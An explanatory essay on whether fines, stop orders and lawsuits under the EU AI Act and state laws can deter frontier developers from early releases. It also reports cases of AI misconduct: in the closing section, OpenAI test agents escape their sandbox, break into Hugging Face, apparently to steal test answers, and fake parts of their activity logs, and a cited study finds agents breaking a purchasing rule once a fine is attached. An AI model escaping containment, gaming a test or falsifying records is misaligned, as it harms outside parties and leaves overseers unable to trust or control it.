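# Whether legal penalties can slow AI deployment, and what makes them credible to companies

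## When does breaking a rule cost an AI company more than following it?

Governments control dangerous products partly by threatening their makers with sanctions, meaning any legal consequences of breaking a rule. A company that sells an untested medicine or conceals a defect in a car risks a fine, a lawsuit or an order to stop selling. Economists call it deterrence when the prospect of a sanction prevents a violation. Lawmakers in several countries now apply this method to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

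When a frontier developer finishes a model, it can release it immediately or test it for longer. It can also slow deployment by releasing the model in stages, limiting who gets access, or waiting to use it internally until safeguards are ready. According to a simple economic argument, the law changes the company's choice only when breaking a rule costs it more than following the rule.

In autumn 2026, two AI companies chose to delay their latest models. On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI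 systems act as people intend). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had gone public eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion.

Neither company cited a legal penalty as its reason, although OpenAI's announcement came a day before a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and deterrence matters where they are required to.

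### What waiting costs, and what the law can add

A company's compliance cost is everything it gives up by obeying a rule. If a rule demands more testing, the obvious costs are the testers' salaries and the computing time, but the delay probably costs more. A model earns nothing until it is on sale, though some sales are only postponed, so the company loses less than the full revenue of the missed months. Customers who build their software around a rival's model during the wait may never switch back. Investors who paid for fast growth may sell their shares.

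Caution can also make a company lose its place in a race, meaning competition in which the first to release gains a lasting advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described AI companies as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei (2026) had conceded in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf agreed but concluded that the companies should not set their own pace, because regulation is what rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others.

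The law can set several kinds of loss against what a company loses by waiting. Regulators and courts can impose fines, and people who were harmed can win damages. A court can also make a company surrender the profits of a violation or change how it operates. A stop order, a binding order to halt, withdraw or postpone a product or activity, takes away what the company broke the rule to get. Some laws also penalize individuals with bans from an industry or, at the most severe, prison.

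A sanctioned company often loses more than a court orders it to pay, because customers, investors, staff and partners may trust it less afterwards. The cost of that lost trust is the company's reputational loss.

### Becker's model

The standard way to compare the two sides comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumed that people who break the law do not differ from others in their basic motives. Their benefits and costs differ. A person commits an offense if its expected value to them exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected value as

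$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the income from the offense, $f$ is the punishment converted into money, $p$ is the probability of conviction, and $U$ is how much the offender values each outcome. With probability $p$ the offender keeps the income minus the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it. Becker denied that this requires perfect knowledge or lightning calculation. The assumption is in any case easier to accept for a company with a legal department than for a burglar.

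Suppose a company simply maximizes expected money. Breaking the rule saves it the compliance cost, $k$. With probability $p$ it then suffers the legal penalty, $F$, together with the reputational loss, $L$. It complies when

$$k < p(F + L)$$

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the probability of sanction, $p$, multiplied by the total loss the sanction brings. For a sanction to happen, someone has to discover the violation, prove it and punish it, and $p$ is the probability of all three. The company relies on its own estimate of $p$, so a threat is credible when the company believes the government will carry it out. A severe law that nobody expects the government to enforce has a $p$ close to zero.

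In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer could release a model three months before it finishes the legally required tests. The early release is worth $60 million, not counting sales that would have come later anyway. The company faces a 0.2 probability of a $200 million fine, and for now we assume it expects no damage to its reputation. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $200 million, or $40 million. The company releases early because doing so leaves it $20 million ahead on average.

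Three different changes would make it wait. The fine could rise above $300 million. The probability of sanction could rise above 0.3 with the fine unchanged. Or the sanction could bring a reputational loss: at $150 million, the total loss is $350 million and the expected penalty $70 million. (Anything over $100 million would be enough.)

The first of these thresholds is the gain divided by the probability of punishment, or $60 million ÷ 0.2 = $300 million. A company fined for one violation in five keeps the gains from the other four, so the fine has to outweigh the gains from all five. A fine equal to the gain from one violation deters only if punishment is certain. When punishment is unlikely, a fine can be several times that gain and still be too small to deter.

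The same inequality gives the lowest probability of detection that deters, $k/(F+L)$, which varies widely between rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the formula to India's data protection law, assuming an annual compliance cost of 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), a maximum fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. With those figures, a company complies at any probability above about 3 percent. The threshold in the invented release is 30 percent because the gain from breaking the rule is much larger relative to the penalty. Rules about paperwork and data security may therefore need only a modest chance of detection, while a rule that holds back a valuable product needs a much higher one.

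### Should the fine follow the gain or the harm?

Dividing the gain by the probability gives the smallest fine that stops the violation. Economists who ask what fine is best for society usually reach a different formula. The economics dictionary survey *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) divides the *harm* by the probability. If the harm is $h$ and the probability is $p$, a fine of $h/p$ makes the expected fine equal to $h$, so the company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose.

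The two formulas agree about most bad conduct, where the harm exceeds the gain and a fine based on harm is therefore also large enough to deter. They differ when the gain exceeds the harm. Suppose the early release in the example does $40 million of expected harm. The harm-based fine is $40 million ÷ 0.2, or $200 million, the same fine that failed to deter the company. By Polinsky and Shavell's standard this is not a failure, because the release created $60 million of value and did $40 million of damage. If the expected harm were $500 million, the harm-based fine would be $2.5 billion and the company would wait.

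A legislature has to decide whether to forbid early release or put a price on it. Becker argued that when every offense does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing, the best policy is to set punishment high enough to eliminate the offense. He traced that rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the pain of a punishment must exceed the profit of the crime. Deterrence theory cannot settle whether releasing an undertested AI model does more harm than good, because that depends on the model.

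The law must also specify what triggers the penalty. Suppose the $40 million of expected harm is a 1-in-20 chance of an $800 million accident. A law that punishes releasing a model without tests can use the $200 million fine. A law that punishes only when the accident happens needs a fine of $800 million ÷ 0.2, or $4 billion, to create the same expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell count the smaller fine as an advantage of punishing acts, since companies have limited assets. But they also point out that authorities may find it hard to calculate the expected harm of an act and fairly easy to measure the harm from an accident that has occurred. The difficulty of calculating expected harm is serious for new AI models, whose worst failures may have no precedent.

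### Why a larger fine cannot simply replace a better chance of catching violations

Only the product of probability and loss matters in the inequality, so a $300 million fine at a probability of 0.2, a $3 billion fine at 0.02 and a $100 million fine at 0.6 all produce the same expected penalty of $60 million. Raising the probability requires paying investigators, while writing a larger fine into a statute costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of conviction fall close to zero and raise the punishment to match.

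Enforcement works less smoothly in practice, partly because courts hesitate to impose severe penalties. Becker acknowledged that judges or juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. English criminal law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture and conviction, but the authorities seldom executed people for the less serious capital crimes. If doubling the fine in the example to $400 million made courts half as likely to impose it, the expected penalty would stay at $40 million.

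Whether a larger fine or a more likely one deters more depends on attitudes to risk. To someone who dislikes risk, the last dollar of a heavy fine hurts more than the average dollar, so raising the fine by a tenth deters more than raising its probability by a tenth. The reverse is true for someone who likes risk. Becker cited two studies that used state data on seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had the stronger effect. He read this as a sign that the offenders liked risk. Robbers and car thieves are a poor guide to executives, but executives' own position may also make them respond more to the probability of a fine than to its size. A manager can gain from a launch within the year, through bonuses and shares. The manager can lose their job over a $300 million fine, but a $3 billion fine would not make that loss ten times larger. The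 difference would matter much more to a founder whose fortune consists of company stock.

Delay weakens the threat as well. An early release brings in revenue now, while a fine may come only after years of investigation and appeal. If a company discounts future money at 15 percent a year, a $300 million fine paid in five years is equivalent to about $149 million today, and the expected penalty falls from $60 million to roughly $30 million. Discounting reduces large, rare fines and small, frequent ones by the same proportion if they are equally delayed. But a company has more reason to fight a $3 billion fine to the last appeal than a $100 million one, so large, rare fines probably also arrive later.

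The last limit on a fine is what the company owns. Setting a statutory fine above that amount does not increase what the company can lose.

For such reasons, many writers favor making penalties more certain rather than larger. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers, that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and that a large one may deter it only if it could realistically be caught. Citing a 2013 review of research on deterrence and crime, they conclude that the certainty of a penalty matters far more than its severity. They suggest that governments may get more from investing in monitoring than from raising statutory penalties. Darapaneni and colleagues take a similar view of India, where they consider the fines large enough but the regulator's ability to detect violations weak.

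Better detection deters a company only if the penalty exceeds what it gains by breaking the rule. If an early release is worth $60 million and the whole sanction comes to $50 million, the company releases even when it is certain to pay. Becker's recipe for pure deterrence therefore requires both a probability of punishment close to one and a punishment greater than the gain. The preference for certainty is sound where fines are already large relative to what companies earn by breaking the rule, which needs to be checked first for frontier models.

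### When the threat is too strong

Penalties can also delay releases that would have done more good than harm, which economists call overdeterrence. Suppose the early release in the example still earns $60 million but does only $10 million of expected harm. If the company has a 0.2 probability of being fined $350 million, the expected penalty is $70 million, so it waits. Society gives up $60 million of value to avoid $10 million of harm, a net loss of $50 million. The loss is larger if users would have gained more than they paid, because the company's earnings don't include that benefit. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, gave a personal example of the harm done when technology comes late. His father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years afterwards.

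Mistakes by regulators and courts further weaken deterrence. Suppose a company that releases early faces a 0.2 chance of a $200 million fine, and one that waits and obeys still faces a 0.05 chance of the same fine because the rule is vague or the regulator errs. Obeying then lowers the expected fine by $30 million, instead of the $40 million it would save if obedient companies were never fined. Mistaken fines also cost the law-abiding company $10 million on average, which discourages it from operating at all. Polinsky and Shavell describe both effects. They add that where liability depends on fault, companies often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. For example, a frontier developer unsure whether three months of testing will satisfy a court may test for six.

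Darapaneni and colleagues call the combination of severe penalties and uncertain rules an "innovation-chilling trap", in which companies avoid uses that the regulator would have allowed. To reduce the uncertainty, they propose official guidance, supervised trials, and safe harbors that protect companies which follow stated steps. They also propose penalties in proportion to the violation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of companies that supply AI models and companies that build on them. In the model, audits and fines raise spending on safety but cut the profits from adopting AI, so they might slow adoption. It is unclear how large that effect would be outside the model.

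Proportion also matters once a company has broken a rule. If a late safety report and a release without safeguards carry the same maximum penalty, a company that has missed the reporting deadline has little more to fear from the release. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, is to make sanctions rise with the harm, so that a company that breaks one rule still has a reason not to break a worse one. They also note that the lowest sanctions may have to be so mild that they deter nobody, in order to leave room for harsher ones.

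### Two versions of the claim

The argument that regulation works only when breaking a rule costs more than following it has a strong and a weak version. The strong version claims that a rule doesn't change what a company does until the expected penalty exceeds the cost of compliance. The weak version claims that raising the expected cost of violation makes some companies more cautious, even if not all of them.

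In Becker's model, a penalty has no effect on a single yes-or-no decision unless the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Because that gain differs between companies, raising the penalty can deter more of them without deterring all. Suppose early release is worth $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $60 million and $90 million to five companies. An expected penalty of $40 million makes the first two wait. Raising it to $55 million makes the third wait too, but the last two still release. Becker thought nearly all theories of crime agreed that a greater chance of conviction or a heavier punishment reduces offenses, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly".

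Even a single company rarely has to choose between full compliance and none. It can add two weeks of testing instead of three months, or release to a hundred customers before the public, if that lowers the chance or size of a sanction enough to cover the cost. A penalty too small to secure full compliance can therefore still cause some delay. This makes the weak claim much safer than the strong one, and it means a legislature might still have reason to act even if it could not reach the threshold.

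The word "only" is another problem for the strong claim, because companies may obey rules for reasons unrelated to expected penalties. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reviews two rival explanations of compliance. One is that people obey an authority because they regard it as legitimate. The other is that people learn from a law what others consider acceptable, and follow that norm. Either would produce compliance at fines far below the threshold, and some industries do seem to comply at such fines.

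The same review describes a finding from daycare centers that also casts doubt on the weak claim. When the centers introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, late pickups increased, apparently because parents treated the fine as the price of permission. Okamoto and colleagues found something similar in several AI purchasing agents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a purchasing rule in every trial when its instructions stated the rule as a command, but in only 34 percent of trials when they added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. Other models' behavior did not change, and a chatbot's response to a prompt is weak evidence of how a company's board would respond to a fine. The daycare result deserves more weight. A small fine with a known amount may deter less than a prohibition with no penalty, so introducing one may not make companies more cautious.

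If a company obeyed a rule even though compliance cost it much more than the expected penalty, that would be evidence against the strong claim. Outsiders can seldom be sure they have found such a case, because they don't know the company's compliance cost or its private estimate of the chance of punishment. Amodei said, for example, that the purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay was to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. That may be the whole explanation, or the company may also have calculated that a serious incident would hurt it more than a six-week delay. Comparing what companies did before and after a change in the penalty, or in the chance of incurring it, therefore provides better evidence than a company's own account of why it waited.

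## How large are the penalties AI companies face now?

Four AI-specific laws could punish a frontier developer that releases a model before finishing its safety work: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The maximum fine in Europe rises with a company's revenue, while the states set fixed sums of $1 million to $3 million per violation. A developer could also face penalties under general consumer law and private lawsuits, and the totals would depend on how many violations or victims a court counts.

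### Europe's percentage fines

The AI Act has a separate penalty clause for companies that supply general-purpose models. As currently written, *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine such a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can impose the fine if the company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. The rules require suppliers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a company that releases one without doing so could be fined.

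The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Act's highest maximum, 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, applies only to practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one of them on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. A company that released an image generator without safeguards might violate that ban. But releasing a general-purpose model three months early would not normally violate any of the bans, so the relevant maximum for the timing of most releases is 3 percent.

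The AI Act treats a developer's own chatbot or coding tool as an "AI system", separate from the model inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained in July over most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can fine the company up to 3 percent of turnover for breaking the rules and up to 1 percent for giving misleading information. It can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day that the company ignores an order.

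When officials set a fine over an AI system, they may consider what the company gained from the violation or the losses it avoided. The clause on general-purpose models mentions the gravity and duration of the violation but not the gain. However, it requires fines to be "dissuasive", which may let the Commission consider the gain anyway.

### Three similar state laws

The state laws fine large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General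 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same two amounts. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois delays some duties, including yearly outside audits, until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

All three states punish companies for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow their own safety frameworks. Illinois will also punish them for failing to hire an auditor. None of the three punishes the release of an undertested model as such. Releasing a model after one month of testing is a violation if the company promised three months in its framework, but it may not be if the company promised only whatever testing it thinks appropriate.

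A company can also rewrite its framework. New York and Illinois require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so it might loosen its testing rules, release the model, and explain the change afterwards. The Attorney General could still argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages risk, but that is harder to prove than a missed test.

New York and Illinois also forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but its specific penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

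Both legislatures had considered larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes amendments that cut New York's maximum fines by nine-tenths as well. A first violation could originally have cost a company $10 million, and each later one $30 million.

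Small fines are easier to defend if the laws are meant to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Publishing a report costs a frontier developer very little, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine may be enough to make it publish. The same fine is a much weaker reason to follow a framework that would delay a valuable product.

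### How long it takes to earn the fine

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, the company would bring in $68 billion a year, or about $130,000 a minute. The table shows how quickly its revenue would cover each maximum penalty.

| Sanction | Maximum | Time to earn it |
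|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices | 7% of turnover ($4.8 billion) | 26 days |
| EU: rules for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover ($2.0 billion) | 11 days |
| EU: misleading information about an AI system | 1% of turnover ($680 million) | under 4 days |
| EU: each day of ignoring an order about an AI system | 5% of average daily turnover ($9.3 million) | 72 minutes |
| New York and Illinois: each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
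| California: any violation; New York and Illinois: first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois: each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | half a second |

The $30 million that New York gave up would have taken Anthropic about four hours to earn. Restoring the original maximum penalties would make little difference to a company of this size.

The European amounts in the table are illustrations, because the Act bases penalties on the preceding year's turnover. The choice of year makes a large difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that quarter was typical of 2025, 3 percent of the year's revenue would be about $170 million, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

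Under a similar clause in EU competition law, the relevant year is the one before the Commission's decision. If the same reading applies to AI, a long investigation raises the maximum fine on a growing company. Companies discount future losses, so later fines normally deter less, but here the maximum could grow faster than companies discount it.

The maximum is also higher for a company that earns most of its money outside AI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets the 3 percent as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so its maximum would exceed $12 billion, about six times Anthropic's figure in the table. Releasing a model early is probably not worth six times as much to Google as to Anthropic, so the threat of a fine is a stronger deterrent for Google.

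The state fines look even smaller when compared with the potential harm. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a violation has a 20% chance of being sanctioned, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which matches the expected penalty to the expected harm, $200,000 is enough only for a violation that adds at most a 1-in-5,000 chance of a billion-dollar accident.

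### What counts as one violation

Most maximum penalties in American law apply per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The state AI laws do not define the term precisely. An attorney general could argue that every untested model, every broken promise in a framework, or even every day of non-compliance is a separate violation.

The hypothetical early release was worth $60 million and had a 0.2 probability of sanction, so deterring it would require a total loss above $300 million. If a court counted each of 90 days as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $90 million in California and $268 million in New York, where each violation after the first can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. The company would still be better off releasing early, and a court might well reject such an aggressive way of counting.

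Counting has a much larger effect under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two defendants and describes more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing. If each incident is one violation, the total for 80 is

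$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. If the court instead counted each misled consumer as a violation, 100,000 misled consumers would bring the maximum penalty to $250 million per defendant.

A California case against Johnson & Johnson shows that such totals are possible. In 2020 a San Diego judge found that the company had deceived doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted individual deceptive communications, including marketing materials and the instructions packed with the devices, and arrived at 275,195 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a companion law on false advertising. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalty came to about $344 million.

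In 2022 an appeals court reduced the penalty to $302 million, removing the violations based on conversations between sales representatives and doctors because the state had not proved what the representatives said. Prosecutors therefore need a large number of communications and evidence of what each kind contained. Judges also have to weigh the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets when setting the amount, so a company with ten million misled users would be unlikely to face the full $25 billion.

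Counting a violation for each person reached punishes deception more than haste. A false safety claim on a popular website may reach millions of people, and each could count as a separate violation. If a company releases an undertested model and openly says so, it has deceived nobody. Prosecutors would have to argue that the release itself was unlawful or unfair, and it might count as only one violation. Consumer law may therefore give companies a stronger reason to disclose that they skipped tests than to run them.

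The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an existing order or certain rules.

### Surrendered profits and private claims

In the OpenAI case, California is also asking the court to make the company return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. The advantage of this remedy over a fixed fine is that it rises with the company's gain. But like a fine equal to the gain, it deters by itself only if punishment is certain.

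Surrendering the profit does reduce the fine that deterrence requires. If the company loses the gain $k$ whenever a court punishes it, and pays a fine $F$ as well, it waits when $k < p(k + F)$, which means

$$F > \frac{k(1-p)}{p}$$

For the $60 million release at a probability of 0.2, the necessary fine falls from $300 million to $240 million.

However, the remedy may be poorly suited to frontier developers. Fortune reported that Anthropic made an operating loss in a quarter when it took in $17 billion. A company can gain customers and investors by releasing early without making a profit that a court could identify. Even if the company did profit, the court would have to separate what it earned by releasing three months early from what it would have earned anyway.

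The state AI laws give people harmed by a violation little ability to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws. California's law has no such provision, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. It does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. One exception is a September 2026 California law on companion chatbots, which lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue the operators. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the other AI and privacy bills from that session leave enforcement to public officials.

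Private claims under older laws can be very expensive. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement was 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. It also exceeded Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, although a year later the company brought in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

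The claim was so large because copyright law sets damages for each work, and the authors did not have to prove what each copy had cost them. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. Damages would have been about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 per work. At the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement, they would have been about $72 billion, far more than the company could pay.

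The case shows how large private claims can get, but it is a poor guide to claims about unsafe releases. It concerned how Anthropic obtained its books, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was legal. Someone injured by an undertested model would usually have to prove the injury, its cause and its cost, with no fixed sum per victim to claim instead. A legislature that wanted private claims to influence release dates would probably achieve more by setting a fixed amount for each person affected than by only granting a right to sue.

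### Which sanctions come close to the value of releasing early?

As of early December 2026, no fine on a frontier developer under the AI Act or SB 53 was publicly known. The Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. California brought its case against OpenAI under consumer and public nuisance law instead of SB 53, and New York and Illinois could not yet impose AI-specific penalties. The largest sums in the comparison so far, the mesh penalty and the authors' settlement, came from older laws.

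Outsiders do not know what an early release is worth to a company, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If a three-month lead raises Anthropic's quarterly revenue by 5 percent, or $850 million, and half of that remains after computing costs, the gain is $425 million. If the probability of being fined the European maximum of about $2 billion is 0.2, the expected penalty is $408 million, slightly less than the gain. If the fine were based on 2025 turnover, the expected penalty would be only about $34 million.

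The European fine can approach the value of an early release, but only if the Commission imposes close to the maximum and calculates it from recent turnover. A fine of half the maximum would have to be twice as likely to produce the same expected penalty. The state fines are far too small to approach that value, since California would have to prove about 2,000 violations to produce the same expected penalty. They may still be large enough to make companies publish their safety documents.

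A stop order could cost a company more than any of these fines. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, which equals 12 percent of a quarter's turnover. A company that earns more than 12 percent of its revenue in Europe would therefore lose more revenue in three months out of that market than it would pay in the largest possible fine. Withdrawing the model also takes away the company's head start, which a fine paid years later does not.

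A company that ignores an order to withdraw a model risks another fine of up to 3 percent of annual turnover. After that, the fine gives it no further reason to comply. Daily payments are meant to solve this because they grow until the company obeys. Article 101 mentions such payments but sets no rate for models, though the AI Office can charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover over a company's own chatbot or other system. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to equal the 3 percent fine.

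Even the maximum daily penalty could be less than what a company earns by staying on the European market. If a company gets a fifth of its revenue from Europe and keeps half of that after costs, staying earns it 10 percent of its total daily revenue, while the penalty for defiance takes 5 percent. Further fines and the loss of customers' trust could easily make defiance unprofitable, but the daily payments alone would not. A fast-growing company would pay less than 5 percent of its current revenue, because the penalty is based on the previous year's turnover.

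## How likely is a violation to be found and punished?

The 0.2 probability of sanction for the early release in the running example is so far only an assumption. Several things have to happen before a company pays a penalty. Its conduct has to fall under a rule, and someone with the power to act has to find out about it. An authority then needs enough staff and evidence to bring a case and has to prove it, and the sanction has to survive any appeal.

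### How moderate chances multiply to a small one

The probability of sanction is the product of the chances of the five steps:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Each term is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have. The table uses invented figures for a frontier developer that releases a model three months before finishing the required tests.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
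|---|---|---|
| The conduct falls under a rule | 80% | 80% |
| Someone who can act on it learns of it | 50% | 40% |
| An authority has the staff and evidence for a case | 60% | 24% |
| The authority proves the case | 70% | 17% |
| The sanction survives appeal | 85% | 14% |

Each step is at least as likely as not to happen, but the chance that they all happen and the company is fined is only one in seven. The fine would therefore have to exceed $420 million to outweigh the $60 million gain, compared with $300 million at a probability of 0.2. The lower probability also changes the rough estimate for Anthropic, where the European maximum fine is about $2 billion. At 0.2, the expected fine was about $400 million, close to the $425 million value of a three-month lead. At one in seven, it is only about $290 million.

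A government gains most by improving the weakest step, because that step has the most room to improve. Raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 90 percent raises the overall probability of punishment from 14 to 26 percent, while making every sanction immune to appeal raises it only to 17 percent. Better investigators and tougher judges make no difference if no rule covers the conduct.

The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. An accident that makes the news gives investigators a lead, a victim and a political reason to act, while a skipped test that harms nobody may leave no trace outside the company. Suppose an early release has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a public accident, and the probability of a sanction is 60 percent if the accident happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall probability of a sanction is then 10.5 percent. An executive who puts the chance of an accident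 at 1 in 100 would estimate 5.6 percent. The law therefore deters a confident company less than a worried one, even though overconfident companies most need to slow down.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. About 700 agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to the test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, Xinhua reported.

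OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of Congress asked for records, with little success. California sued in November, and the European Commission is considering a formal investigation. As of early December, no authority was publicly known to have sanctioned OpenAI over the incident.

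The case is unusually favorable to law enforcement because it had an identifiable victim, a famous defendant and a public admission. But it concerned internal testing rather than a product release, and some of the legal obstacles would be smaller in a case against a company that sold an undertested model.

### Did the conduct fall under a rule?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

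The law sets a high threshold for the incidents it covers. A California State Assembly analysis lists harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control or the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if either causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack involved none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

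This last category comes closest to covering what happened. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the exemption for evaluations doesn't apply. The state's emergency office evidently read the law more narrowly.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants a stronger SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The amended law would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

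Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued on 16 November under two older, broader laws: the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict controls, ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". None of these claims has been through a trial.

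OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem found by "every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It promised to keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

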